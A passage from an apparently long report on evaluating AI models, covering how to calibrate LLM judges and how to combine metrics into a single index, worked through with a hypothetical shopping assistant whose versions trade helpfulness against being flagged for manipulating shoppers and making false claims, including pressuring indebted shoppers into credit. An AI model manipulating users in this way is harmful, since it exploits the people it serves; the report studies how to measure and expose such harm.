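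Fiedler recommends reporting each system's J and the difference in J between systems, both with intervals. This check would have caught the biology case, but not the error on mathematics questions. There, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

Separate error rates for each system avoid the shared assumption but require many more labels. In the biology case, they produced an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler had better results with a refined form of prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the human-labelled rate in a sample of one system's outputs. It then adjusts that rate by the gap between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on the sample, giving the adjustment less weight if the judge is poor. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but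 it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the interval still excluded the true lead of 4.8. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, the method needs a representative sample of the system's outputs, so the company couldn't fill that sample with staged manipulation.

Crayton shows that high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The scorer with an F1 of 0.916 labelled answers to questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists, given after six kinds of prompt. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across these prompts. Based on the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge led to 9.3 points more invented facts than a neutral request to reconsider. Based on the reference labels for the same answers, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

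The evidence is limited because the reference labels came from another LLM and the differences between the false-alarm rates were not statistically significant. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates would take about 292 negative cases per prompt. Still, labelling matched cases is sensible. For the shopping assistant, people could label A's and B's conversations with the same shoppers and check directly whether the 9-point difference remains.

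### How far the judge's set-up moves the result

A judge's error rates are specific to its model and prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them to grade six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt. The rate varied by 39.6 percentage points in the copyright category but stayed at zero in harassment. Most of the variation came from rewording prompts without changing their structure or framing.

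The rankings were steadier than the rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.89 between pairs of prompts. With six models, this means less than one swapped pair on average. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and only models in the middle swapped. A ranking can therefore be fairly reliable even when the rates behind it are not, but unreliable rates are a problem for anyone who wants to put them into an index. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

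A judge can also give nearly the same overall score on repeated runs while changing many individual verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke ran the same judge several times on the same answers, with the same instructions, a pinned model version and the setting that minimizes randomness. The verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point.

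Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes but moved the score by only half a point. Asking for a verdict without reasoning lowered the score by 4.09 points and changed 41.6% of outcomes, mainly by producing more ties. That prompt also dropped other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

For the shopping assistant, then, a stable 12% flag rate doesn't show that the judge flags the same 120 conversations each time. The count of 110 successful conversations that were also flagged depends on which conversations the judge flags, as does any decision to remove or investigate a particular one. The company should rerun the judge unchanged and see how many of the 110 it flags again.

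Replacing the judge can have only a modest effect on scores if the new one is well tested. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved three tests in its Intelligence Index from older judges to GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had chosen for strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. The same release updated a banking test, so the new judge may not account for all of these changes. A change in one component's score also has a smaller effect on the index as a whole. Artificial Analysis published scores under the new version for all models, which keeps them comparable. A company that compares one model's score under last year's judge with another's under this year's could mistake the effect of changing judges for a difference between the models.

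### Adjusting for length and style

The correction for false alarms and misses works for yes-or-no verdicts, but the helpfulness score runs from 0 to 100 and needs a different correction. The simplest is to have people grade a sample of answers on the same scale, then subtract the judge's average error for each version from that version's score. If the judge is known to favour some feature, such as long answers, a regression can estimate how many points that feature adds so they can be subtracted.

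HealthBench Professional, a test that grades medical answers against rubrics, uses a simple formula to adjust scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjusted score as the original score minus c × (length − 2,000), with length in characters. On a scale from 0 to 100, c is 2.94 points per 1,000 characters for HealthBench Professional and 7.84 points for a related test, HealthBench Hard.

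The choice of c can change how models rank. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B scored 25.3 after the length adjustment and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would score about 42 and GPT-5.6-sol about 39, so the length penalty reverses their order. Readers need both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, because longer answers may earn some of their extra points by being more complete.

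In the benchmark runs for *InclusionMed* (2026), the testers adjusted every grade before averaging and limited only the final mean to the range 0 to 100. Limiting individual grades would cancel part of the adjustment for the best and worst answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) keeps any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, so that a dangerous answer can't gain points for being brief.

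*POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) uses a fuller regression to estimate several biases together. It models a system's rating as a base rating plus terms for length, position, formality and other features, and gives each feature the same weight for all systems. With LLM judges, length was worth about 48 rating points on average and the favoured position about 38. At the time, 50 points separated the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena.

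Length shifted human judges' verdicts by 41 points, while position had almost no effect. The human and LLM verdicts came from different datasets, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people also prefer longer answers. Whether to remove that preference depends on what the report claims. It should probably stay in a report on what shoppers like, but it may be better to remove it in a report on how well the assistant solves their problems.

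*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes Bayesian generalised linear models for the same purpose. These predict each grade from terms such as the system's quality, the answer's length, and whether the judge belongs to the same family as the system. Bayesian estimation gives a range of plausible values for every term, so the estimate of the system's quality reflects uncertainty about the judge's biases. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data. For real data, the design of the test matters as much as the statistical model. If one judge grades everything and only B belongs to its family, no regression can separate B's quality from the judge's favouritism. Keeman and Keeman could separate the two because each of their judges graded every family.

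It would be a mistake to remove the effect of length from the manipulation flag without checking it against human labels. A longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to manipulate someone, so the extra flags may be right.

### When a panel of judges helps

A common response to an unreliable judge is to use several and take a majority vote. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or 6.1%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) uses this formula but prints 5.7%, which leaves out the case where all three are wrong. It calculates that the error rises to 11.4% if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6.

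Real judges make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by the majority of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With that correlation, nine votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

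The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so even a unanimous verdict could be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise finds that the median of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate single judge, although the comparison favours the single judge because the same data was used to pick it.

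A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since it tends to beat its average member. It can also limit the damage from one unusual judge. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, excludes any judge from the same company as the model being graded. It takes the median score when three judges remain and the mean when only two do. If three judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is about 0.67, a score that no judge gave. But *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that no such rule for combining scores can work without further information once half or more of the judges are unreliable.

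Averaging judges' scores does the most harm for rare safety failures. In Keeman and Keeman's experiment, the Anthropic judge marked 30.8% of replies to people in crisis as failures, the OpenAI judge 26.7%, and the Gemini judge 9.7%. In one conversation, the user was holding blades, and the assistant was kind but neither offered resources nor involved the parent who was present. The Gemini judge gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling. The three judges' average was above 3, so the reply did not count as a failure, which required a score below 2.5.

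If three judges give scores of 2, 2 and 5, the lenient judge raises the mean to 3 even though the other two saw a failure. The median is still 2. But if the scores are 1, 4 and 4 and the strict judge is right, the mean is 3 and the median is 4, so neither reveals the failure. When most of the judges share a blind spot, they will outvote the one who doesn't.

Keeman and Keeman built a rival judge, and their human reference was a single psychologist who had helped design the test and scored only about 11 crisis replies. Their figures therefore can't establish which judge is most accurate, but the arithmetic of averaging doesn't depend on them.

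For severe failures, the company could have a person read every conversation that any judge flags. If two judges like the one in the example made independent errors, this would raise sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.96 but lower specificity from 0.98 to 0.96. In B's 1,000 conversations, the person would read about 12 real cases and 39 false alarms, which is manageable, but the raw flag rate would be even further from the true failure rate. Whatever rule the panel uses to combine verdicts, the company should calibrate the combined verdict as if it came from a single judge.

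### Checks before combining a judged score

A judged score should pass these checks before it goes into an index or a comparison with other metrics:

1. People who haven't seen the judge's verdicts have labelled a calibration set, and the sensitivity and specificity come with intervals. For a graded score such as helpfulness, people have graded a sample on the same scale. The company hasn't yet done this for A's 92 and B's 78.
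2. The labelled sample includes conversations from every version, and the error rates are similar enough for a shared correction. If they aren't, use separate corrections or human labels for the comparison.
3. The corrected difference is larger than its uncertainty. A's excess over B passes, provided that check 2 does. B's own rate could be zero, so an index shouldn't treat 1.3% as an exact figure.
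4. An unchanged rerun and a few reasonable rewordings of the prompt leave the conclusion in place. Each rewording needs its own error rates, because a stricter prompt may raise the flag rate without being more accurate.
5. The conclusion survives a judge from another model family and, for graded scores, an adjustment for length. If it doesn't, more human labels have to decide which result to trust.
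6. The judge's model version and prompt are fixed for all the systems in the comparison. After any change to either, the company regrades every version and repeats the calibration.

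## Building a single index: scales, weights and formulas

Statisticians were combining many metrics into one number long before anyone ranked chatbots, mostly to compare countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a review of more than 160 such indices. Four of its steps matter most here: choosing the metrics, putting them on a common scale, weighting them, and combining them with a formula. Any of these can change which version of the shopping assistant ranks first.

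The calculations below use the judge's raw flag rates of 12%, 3% and 1%, so that each one varies only the choice being discussed. A real index should start from the corrected rates, which already put B 0.2 points ahead of A in the plain average.

### Which metrics go in

A metric belongs in an average if the company would accept a slightly worse result on it in return for a better result on something else. If the company would never accept more manipulation, whatever the gain elsewhere, manipulation needs a gate instead. The count of successful conversations that were also flagged should stay out of the index because it reuses two metrics already in it, and it works better as a diagnostic.

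Overlapping metrics can distort an index. If two metrics with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, the index gives that thing a weight of w₁ + w₂. A high correlation isn't enough to tell whether two metrics measure the same thing. In one index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD handbook leaves open whether they should count as one thing or two. The same question applies to the manipulation flag and the false-claim check. Both fall from A to B, but they support different claims, so it makes sense to keep both.

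Splitting a metric has a similar effect. Suppose the judge replaced the helpfulness score with separate scores for clarity, tone and completeness, and each version's three scores equalled its present helpfulness score. With equal weights for all six metrics, A's lead over B would grow from half a point to five points, even though neither assistant had changed. The company can prevent this by averaging related metrics first and then averaging the group averages.

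### Choosing a common scale

The four metrics may still need normalising even though they all run from 0 to 100, because they use very different amounts of that range. The gap between the best and worst version is 22 points for helpfulness, 11 for manipulation, 10 for success and 8 for false claims. *Weighting methods*, a set of JRC training slides, notes that equal weighting "does not mean equal 'contribution'". One reason is that a metric that varies more has more influence on the ranking. Helpfulness has the most influence here, and it is the only score that the company hasn't checked against human grades.

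There are three common ways to rescale:

- **Worst to best.** The worst version gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between. B's helpfulness becomes (78 − 70) / (92 − 70), or 0.36.
- **Standardisation.** Each score becomes its distance from the mean of the three versions, divided by their standard deviation.
- **Fixed limits.** The company decides before the test which results earn 0 and 100. Suppose it gives 100 for a harm rate of 0% and 0 for a harm rate of 20%, with a straight line between them. A's 12% of flagged conversations then earns 40 points, and its 9% with false claims earns 55.

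The averages come out as follows, with the 20% limit as invented as the rest of the example:

| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rates subtracted from 100 | 88.75 | 88.25 | 85.5 |
| Worst to best | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Standardised | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Fixed limits | 67.75 | 84.25 | 83.5 |

On the worst-to-best scale, A has two ones and two zeros, because it is best on helpfulness and success and worst on the two harms. C has the opposite pattern. B has the highest score because it is in between on three metrics and tied for best on false claims. Rescaling stretches narrow ranges, so A now loses more from its 8-point deficit to B on false claims than it gains from its 14-point lead in helpfulness. One point of helpfulness offsets five more flagged conversations per thousand, compared with ten in the plain average.

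A weakness of this scale is that a version's score depends on the other versions in the table. Without C, A and B would each be best on two metrics and worst on two, and both would score 0.50. B's lead therefore depends on C, which the company may not intend to release. A very bad version can also distort the scale. If the company added a fourth version that the judge flagged in 60% of conversations, A's manipulation score would rise from 0 to 0.81.

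Fixed limits avoid this problem, but somebody has to justify them. With a limit of 20%, one point of helpfulness offsets only two more flagged conversations per thousand. Subtracting harm rates from 100 also sets a limit, of 100%. An assistant then scores zero only if it manipulates every shopper, and scores 50 if it manipulates half of them. If the company applies the same limit to both harms, B leads A for any limit below about 89%. A's half-point lead in the plain average therefore depends on a limit that few people would choose deliberately.

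Fixed limits are harder to set for a judge-graded score because the scale varies from judge to judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe averaged 189 points below it, yet all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). A helpfulness score of 78 therefore has no fixed meaning until people have graded a sample of the same conversations.

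### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, one point on a metric with weight w₁ makes up for w₁/w₂ points on a metric with weight w₂. The weights therefore set trade-offs between metrics, but people usually choose them as if they measured importance, a mismatch the OECD handbook warns about. If managers rate the importance of manipulation from 1 to 10, their ratings don't measure the trade-off. It is better to ask them how many more correct orders would justify one more manipulated shopper.

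Most composite indices use equal weights. These are easy to explain, but according to the OECD they can also hide a lack of evidence or agreement. For the shopping assistant, a small change from equal weights reverses the ranking. Equal weights give the two harms 50% of the total, and B overtakes A in the plain average once the harms have more than 52.8%, if the weight is split equally within each pair of benefits and harms.

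The OECD handbook describes several ways to choose weights. In a budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the metrics, which works for up to about ten or twelve metrics. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the metrics two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. This takes longer but exposes contradictory answers. Statistical methods derive weights from the correlations between metrics without using anyone's opinion, but correlations don't show how much manipulation is acceptable.

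Conjoint analysis probably suits the shopping assistant best. People choose between whole scenarios, such as 84% success with 12% manipulation or 79% success with 3%, and a statistical model infers from their choices how much success they would give up for less manipulation. However, the method needs many respondents, and the results depend on who they are and how the scenarios are worded.

The OECD handbook shows how much the weighting method matters by applying several to an index of technological achievement with eight metrics and 23 countries. The weight on patents ranged from 9% to 17%. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with the analytic hierarchy process, while the Netherlands fell from sixth to eleventh. Finland was first or joint first under every method. A clear leader can stay first when the weights change, but A and B are too close for the company to rely on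 a single set of weights.

### The hidden weights in a judge's overall verdict

The company could avoid these decisions by asking the judge which version is better overall. The judge's verdict would still depend on some mixture of criteria, but nobody would have chosen the weights or be able to inspect them.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to find out what such a mixture looks like. They asked judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark for a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall one. They then calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged across four judges of the time:

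| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style scores correlated almost perfectly with the overall score, and conciseness scores hardly at all. Safety was in between, but it could have little effect on the ranking because most models had nearly identical safety scores.

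These correlations aren't weights, because good models tend to do well on several criteria at once, and style could track the overall score without causing it. Feuer and colleagues therefore altered the best-scoring model's answers and had a judge grade them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. This is better evidence than the correlations that the judge gave more weight to manner than to accuracy, although one wrong fact is a smaller change than a sarcastic tone throughout. The results are from 2024, and current judges may weigh the criteria differently.

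Another possible explanation is the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression influences the scores for separate criteria. If a judge gives an answer high marks for style because it likes the answer overall, the style score partly repeats the overall verdict. People who grade essays do this too. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a grader's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and grader severity.

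In the preregistered comparison, the LLM judges averaged 0.264 and trained human raters 0.148, which suggested that the judges were worse. But the judges had graded Portuguese essays, and the humans English ones with a different rubric. Sunkavalli then had LLM judges grade two of the English essay sets in the same way as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median LLM judge | Two human raters |
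|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But this second comparison wasn't preregistered, and Sunkavalli ran it only after seeing the first result, so the question remains open. LLM judges do show some halo, but there is no good evidence so far that they show more than trained people.

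A simple precaution is to grade each criterion in a separate call. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper judges, this cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. For the shopping assistant, separate calls would make it less likely that a charming conversation gets both a high helpfulness score and a lenient manipulation verdict. The company can then combine the two scores using weights it has chosen and published.

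### Formulas that limit compensation

A plain average lets a high score make up for a low one at a constant rate. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises index builders to consider whether to allow this at all. The usual way to limit it is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, illustrates the difference with three foods scored for safety and taste:

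| Safety | Taste | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The delicious but dangerous food ties for first in the plain average and comes last in the geometric mean. Version A, however, comes first in the geometric mean, with 88.7 to B's 87.7 and C's 84.4, and its lead over B doubles.

The reason is again the scale. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and subtracting harm rates from 100 makes B's scores the uneven ones. B has 78 and 79 on the benefits but 97 and 99 on the harms, while A's scores all lie between 84 and 92. A fourfold increase in manipulation lowers the "not flagged" score by only 9%, from 97 to 88, whereas going from A's helpfulness to B's lowers that score by 15%. A rare harm entered as 100 minus its rate varies so little that the geometric mean barely penalises an increase in it.

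With the fixed limits, where A's harm scores are 40 and 55, the geometric mean works as intended, giving A 64.2, B 84.0 and C 82.7. The company could also enter each harm as the average number of conversations per incident. For manipulation, that would be about 8 for A, 33 for B and 100 for C. The geometric means are then 29.1, 67.3 and 84.8, which puts C first, so the same formula and test results have now produced three different winners. This scale can't be used for an assistant with no incidents, whose score would be infinite.

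The geometric mean is also sensitive to how harshly the judge grades. If a harsher judge took 20 points off every version's helpfulness score, A's lead in the plain average would still be half a point, but its lead in the geometric mean would double again, to about two points.

### Counting ranks instead of points

Index builders can avoid the problem of units by using only each system's rank on each metric. The best-known method is the Borda count. With three systems, the best on each metric gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, and tied systems share their points.

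| Version | Helpfulness | Manipulation | Success | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The Borda count needs no assumption about what a point of helpfulness is worth, which helps when the judge is uncalibrated. But it discards differences that have a clear meaning. A drop from 12% of conversations flagged to 3% earns one point, the same as a drop from 3% to 1%.

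Like the worst-to-best scale, the Borda count depends on which other systems are in the comparison. Without C, A and B would tie at two points each. The OECD handbook gives a stronger example, in which seven metrics rank four countries and the totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the lowest-scoring country is removed, the other three score 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order.

This also happens on real leaderboards. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the leaderboard of GLUE, a set of language tests, by adding its 30 systems in random order. On average, about eight additions changed the Borda ranking of systems already on the list, but none changed their ranking by plain average, which scores each system on its own. *Beyond Arrow* gives a similar example in which models from an older language-model benchmark are ranked by accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama 2,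 which came last, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

Another method, pairwise majority, compares two systems at a time and ranks the one that wins on more metrics higher. A third system can't affect the result for a pair, but the results may form a cycle instead of a ranking. On formal logic questions in the same benchmark, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

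### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. In benchmark terms, the theorem applies whenever there are at least three systems and two metrics. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of metric rankings.
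- If every metric ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two systems depends only on how the metrics rank those two.
- No single metric always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the third condition and pairwise majority fails the first. The theorem covers only rules that take rankings as their input, so it doesn't imply that every combined ranking is arbitrary. It doesn't apply to a plain average of scores on fixed scales, which also uses the size of the differences. But averaging assumes that points on different metrics are comparable, which Rofin and colleagues consider a strong assumption for metrics as different as performance and computing cost.

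The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* argues that this is unreasonable for benchmarks, because real metrics are related in systematic ways. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, where the systems can be arranged in one line so that each metric ranks them lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top-ranked system. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking if the rankings are single-peaked and their number is odd. Pairwise majority then meets the theorem's other conditions as well.

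*Beyond Arrow* tested this on 57 subjects and 83 sets of models. With three measures of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases and pairwise majority was always consistent. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the rankings were single-peaked in only 39.8% of cases, but the majority ranking was consistent in 80.8%. Single-peakedness is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority ranking. The figures also suggest that consistency is easiest when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, and combining them matters least in that case.

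The shopping assistant's metrics are single-peaked if the versions are ordered A, B, C, from most to least pushy. Scores for helpfulness and success are best at the A end, and scores on the two harm metrics are best at the C end. B and C tie on false claims, but the pattern holds whichever of them is ranked first. However, there are four metrics, and an even number allows tied majority votes. A ties with both B and C by two metrics to two, while B beats C by two to one with one tie, so the majority results don't form a consistent ranking.

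Dropping one metric would leave an odd number of metrics, but A's rank would depend on which one was dropped. Without the false-claim check, the majority ranking is A, B, C. If task success is dropped instead, A comes last because B and C both beat it. Even with a consistent rule, the company still has to decide which metrics should count.

If there is no consistent ranking, *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether one system still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. A shortlist is still a usable result, and it avoids presenting a tie as a win. In another collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had an outright winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 produced a shortlist smaller than the full set.

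### Two indices in use

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0.1 is a weighted average with openly stated weights. It has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Test and weight | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, 15% | Judges, using rubrics and comparisons |
| | AutomationBench-AA, 5% | Program |
| | GDP.pdf, 5% | Judge with a rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | Program and judge |
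| | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | Program |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | Program |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset), 10% | Official grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience, 15% | Judge with an answer key |
| | HLE-Diamond, 10% | Judge with an answer key |

If the grading server counts as a program, programs determine 40% of the index, judges 45%, and a mixture of the two the remaining 15%. More than half of the judges' share comes from AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, where the judge only compares an answer with a stored one. The judge has much more freedom in AA-Briefcase, which contains long business projects.

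AA-Briefcase also needs the most elaborate normalisation. Judges compare pairs of submissions for quality of analysis and presentation, and Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated contests of the same kind. From all these wins and losses it calculates an Elo rating, the type of rating used in chess. Such ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so the index uses this formula:

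score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off

The reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a fixed rating of 1,000 and therefore a score of 0.25. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to a model's AA-Briefcase score. At a weight of 15%, this adds 0.75 points to the 0–100 index, the same as a gain of 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, a 100-point Elo gain would add twice as much to the index at the same official weight, so the limits on the scale are in effect a second set of weights.

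The limits are public and don't change when a new model arrives. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Unlike a worst-to-best scale, this protects older scores from later changes.

AA-Omniscience contributes two components to the index. Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, counts for 10%. The non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. A reader who looks up both can see whether a model's higher accuracy reflects more knowledge or just more guessing. Within the index, though, a ten-point gain in accuracy cancels out a twenty-point rise in the hallucination rate.

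The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks in a very different way. It treats each benchmark score as evidence of one underlying ability, much as an IQ test does. Every model m has a capability C, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Nobody has to set a weight for each benchmark by hand, and two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

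The fit also determines how much each benchmark contributes. A test on which a model scores close to 0% or 100% gives little information about its ability, because a wide range of abilities would produce nearly the same score. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. New data can slightly change older models' index values, even if their benchmark results stay the same.

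Using a single ability for each model is justified because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Among the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between them. These figures partly depend on which models were included. When a benchmark's results span many years, the correlation rises because newer models beat much older ones on almost anything. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only a few models in common. Even so, the agreement between categories is high enough for a general capability score to be informative. A specialised model can still get a low ECI even if it excels in its own field.

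### What a single number can and cannot do

Supporters of composite indices argue that one number is easier to understand than a long list and that a headline figure draws attention to the subject. Opponents would choose a good set of metrics and leave them uncombined, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. The OECD handbook reports both positions without choosing between them, but insists on transparency.

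An index is also useful in practice, because a company that can release only one version has to trade the metrics off against each other, and a published formula lets others see and dispute how it did so. If managers just look at five rows and pick A, their weights are as hidden as a judge's. The ECI can also compare models released years apart, because it can span several generations of benchmarks, each of which eventually becomes too easy.

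Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such index has a true unit, which affects the size of differences between models more than their order. On the ECI's curve, with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. This equivalence comes from the curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is standard. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis adds that benchmark designers aim their tests at current models, so an apparent jump in capability may partly reflect a change in the tests.

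Epoch AI agrees that an ECI value means nothing in isolation and that the scale is arbitrary, but it holds that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis disputes this. His argument seems right, but it gives little reason to doubt the ranking, since he calculates that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Readers can therefore use the index with reasonable confidence to judge which of two models is generally more capable, but judging whether progress has doubled in speed requires a consistent unit, which the index may not have.

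An index that mixes helpfulness with manipulation needs such a unit too, because it has to compare the size of a gain in one with the size of a loss in the other. It also lacks the ECI's main justification, which is that the benchmarks behind the ECI mostly rise together and so can plausibly share a common cause. The three versions of the shopping assistant rank in exactly opposite orders on helpfulness and freedom from manipulation (a rank correlation of −1). Three versions are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results don't support the idea that A, B and C have different amounts of a single underlying quality.

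## Helpfulness against manipulation: what a blended score conceals

Version A's half-point lead over version B in the plain average is the sum of four much larger differences:

| Metric | Change from B to A | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 14 points higher | +3.50 |
| Task success | 5 points higher | +1.25 |
| Flagged as manipulative | 9 points higher | −2.25 |
| False claims | 8 points higher | −2.00 |
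| All four | | +0.50 |

A reader who sees only the averages, 88.25 for B and 88.75 for A, can't tell A from a version that placed 20 more correct orders per thousand and otherwise matched B. If the company had moved from B to A in ten equal updates, each would have added nine flagged conversations per thousand and raised the average by 0.05 points. A release check that blocked only updates that lowered the average would have passed all ten.

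In the plain average, each additional point of helpfulness or task success offsets ten more flagged conversations per thousand, however many are already flagged. An assistant with perfect scores for helpfulness and task success, and B's rate of false claims, could therefore manipulate 46% of its shoppers and still tie with B. Few companies would knowingly accept that trade, so it is worth working out such cases before choosing the weights.

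Without the judge's helpfulness score, A would be well behind, since the other three metrics average 91.7 for B and 87.7 for A.

### How a blend hides a harm

In the comparison of A and B, the harm disappears because gains and losses cancel out. Averaging the benefits and the harms separately is enough to reveal it:

| Version | Helpfulness and task success | Not flagged and no false claim | All four |
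|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.0 | 89.5 | 88.75 |
| B | 78.5 | 98.0 | 88.25 |
| C | 72.0 | 99.0 | 85.5 |

From B to A, one average rises by 9.5 points and the other falls by 8.5.

A rare harm can go unnoticed even if nothing else improves. Suppose an update to C makes it pressure two shoppers in a thousand into buying on credit after they have mentioned their debts. The overall average drops from 85.5 to 85.45, and the separate average for harms drops by only 0.1. A yes-or-no flag gives each of these conversations the same weight as a fake "last chance" offer on a pair of socks. The report needs to count the severe cases, because any mean over a thousand conversations will dilute them.

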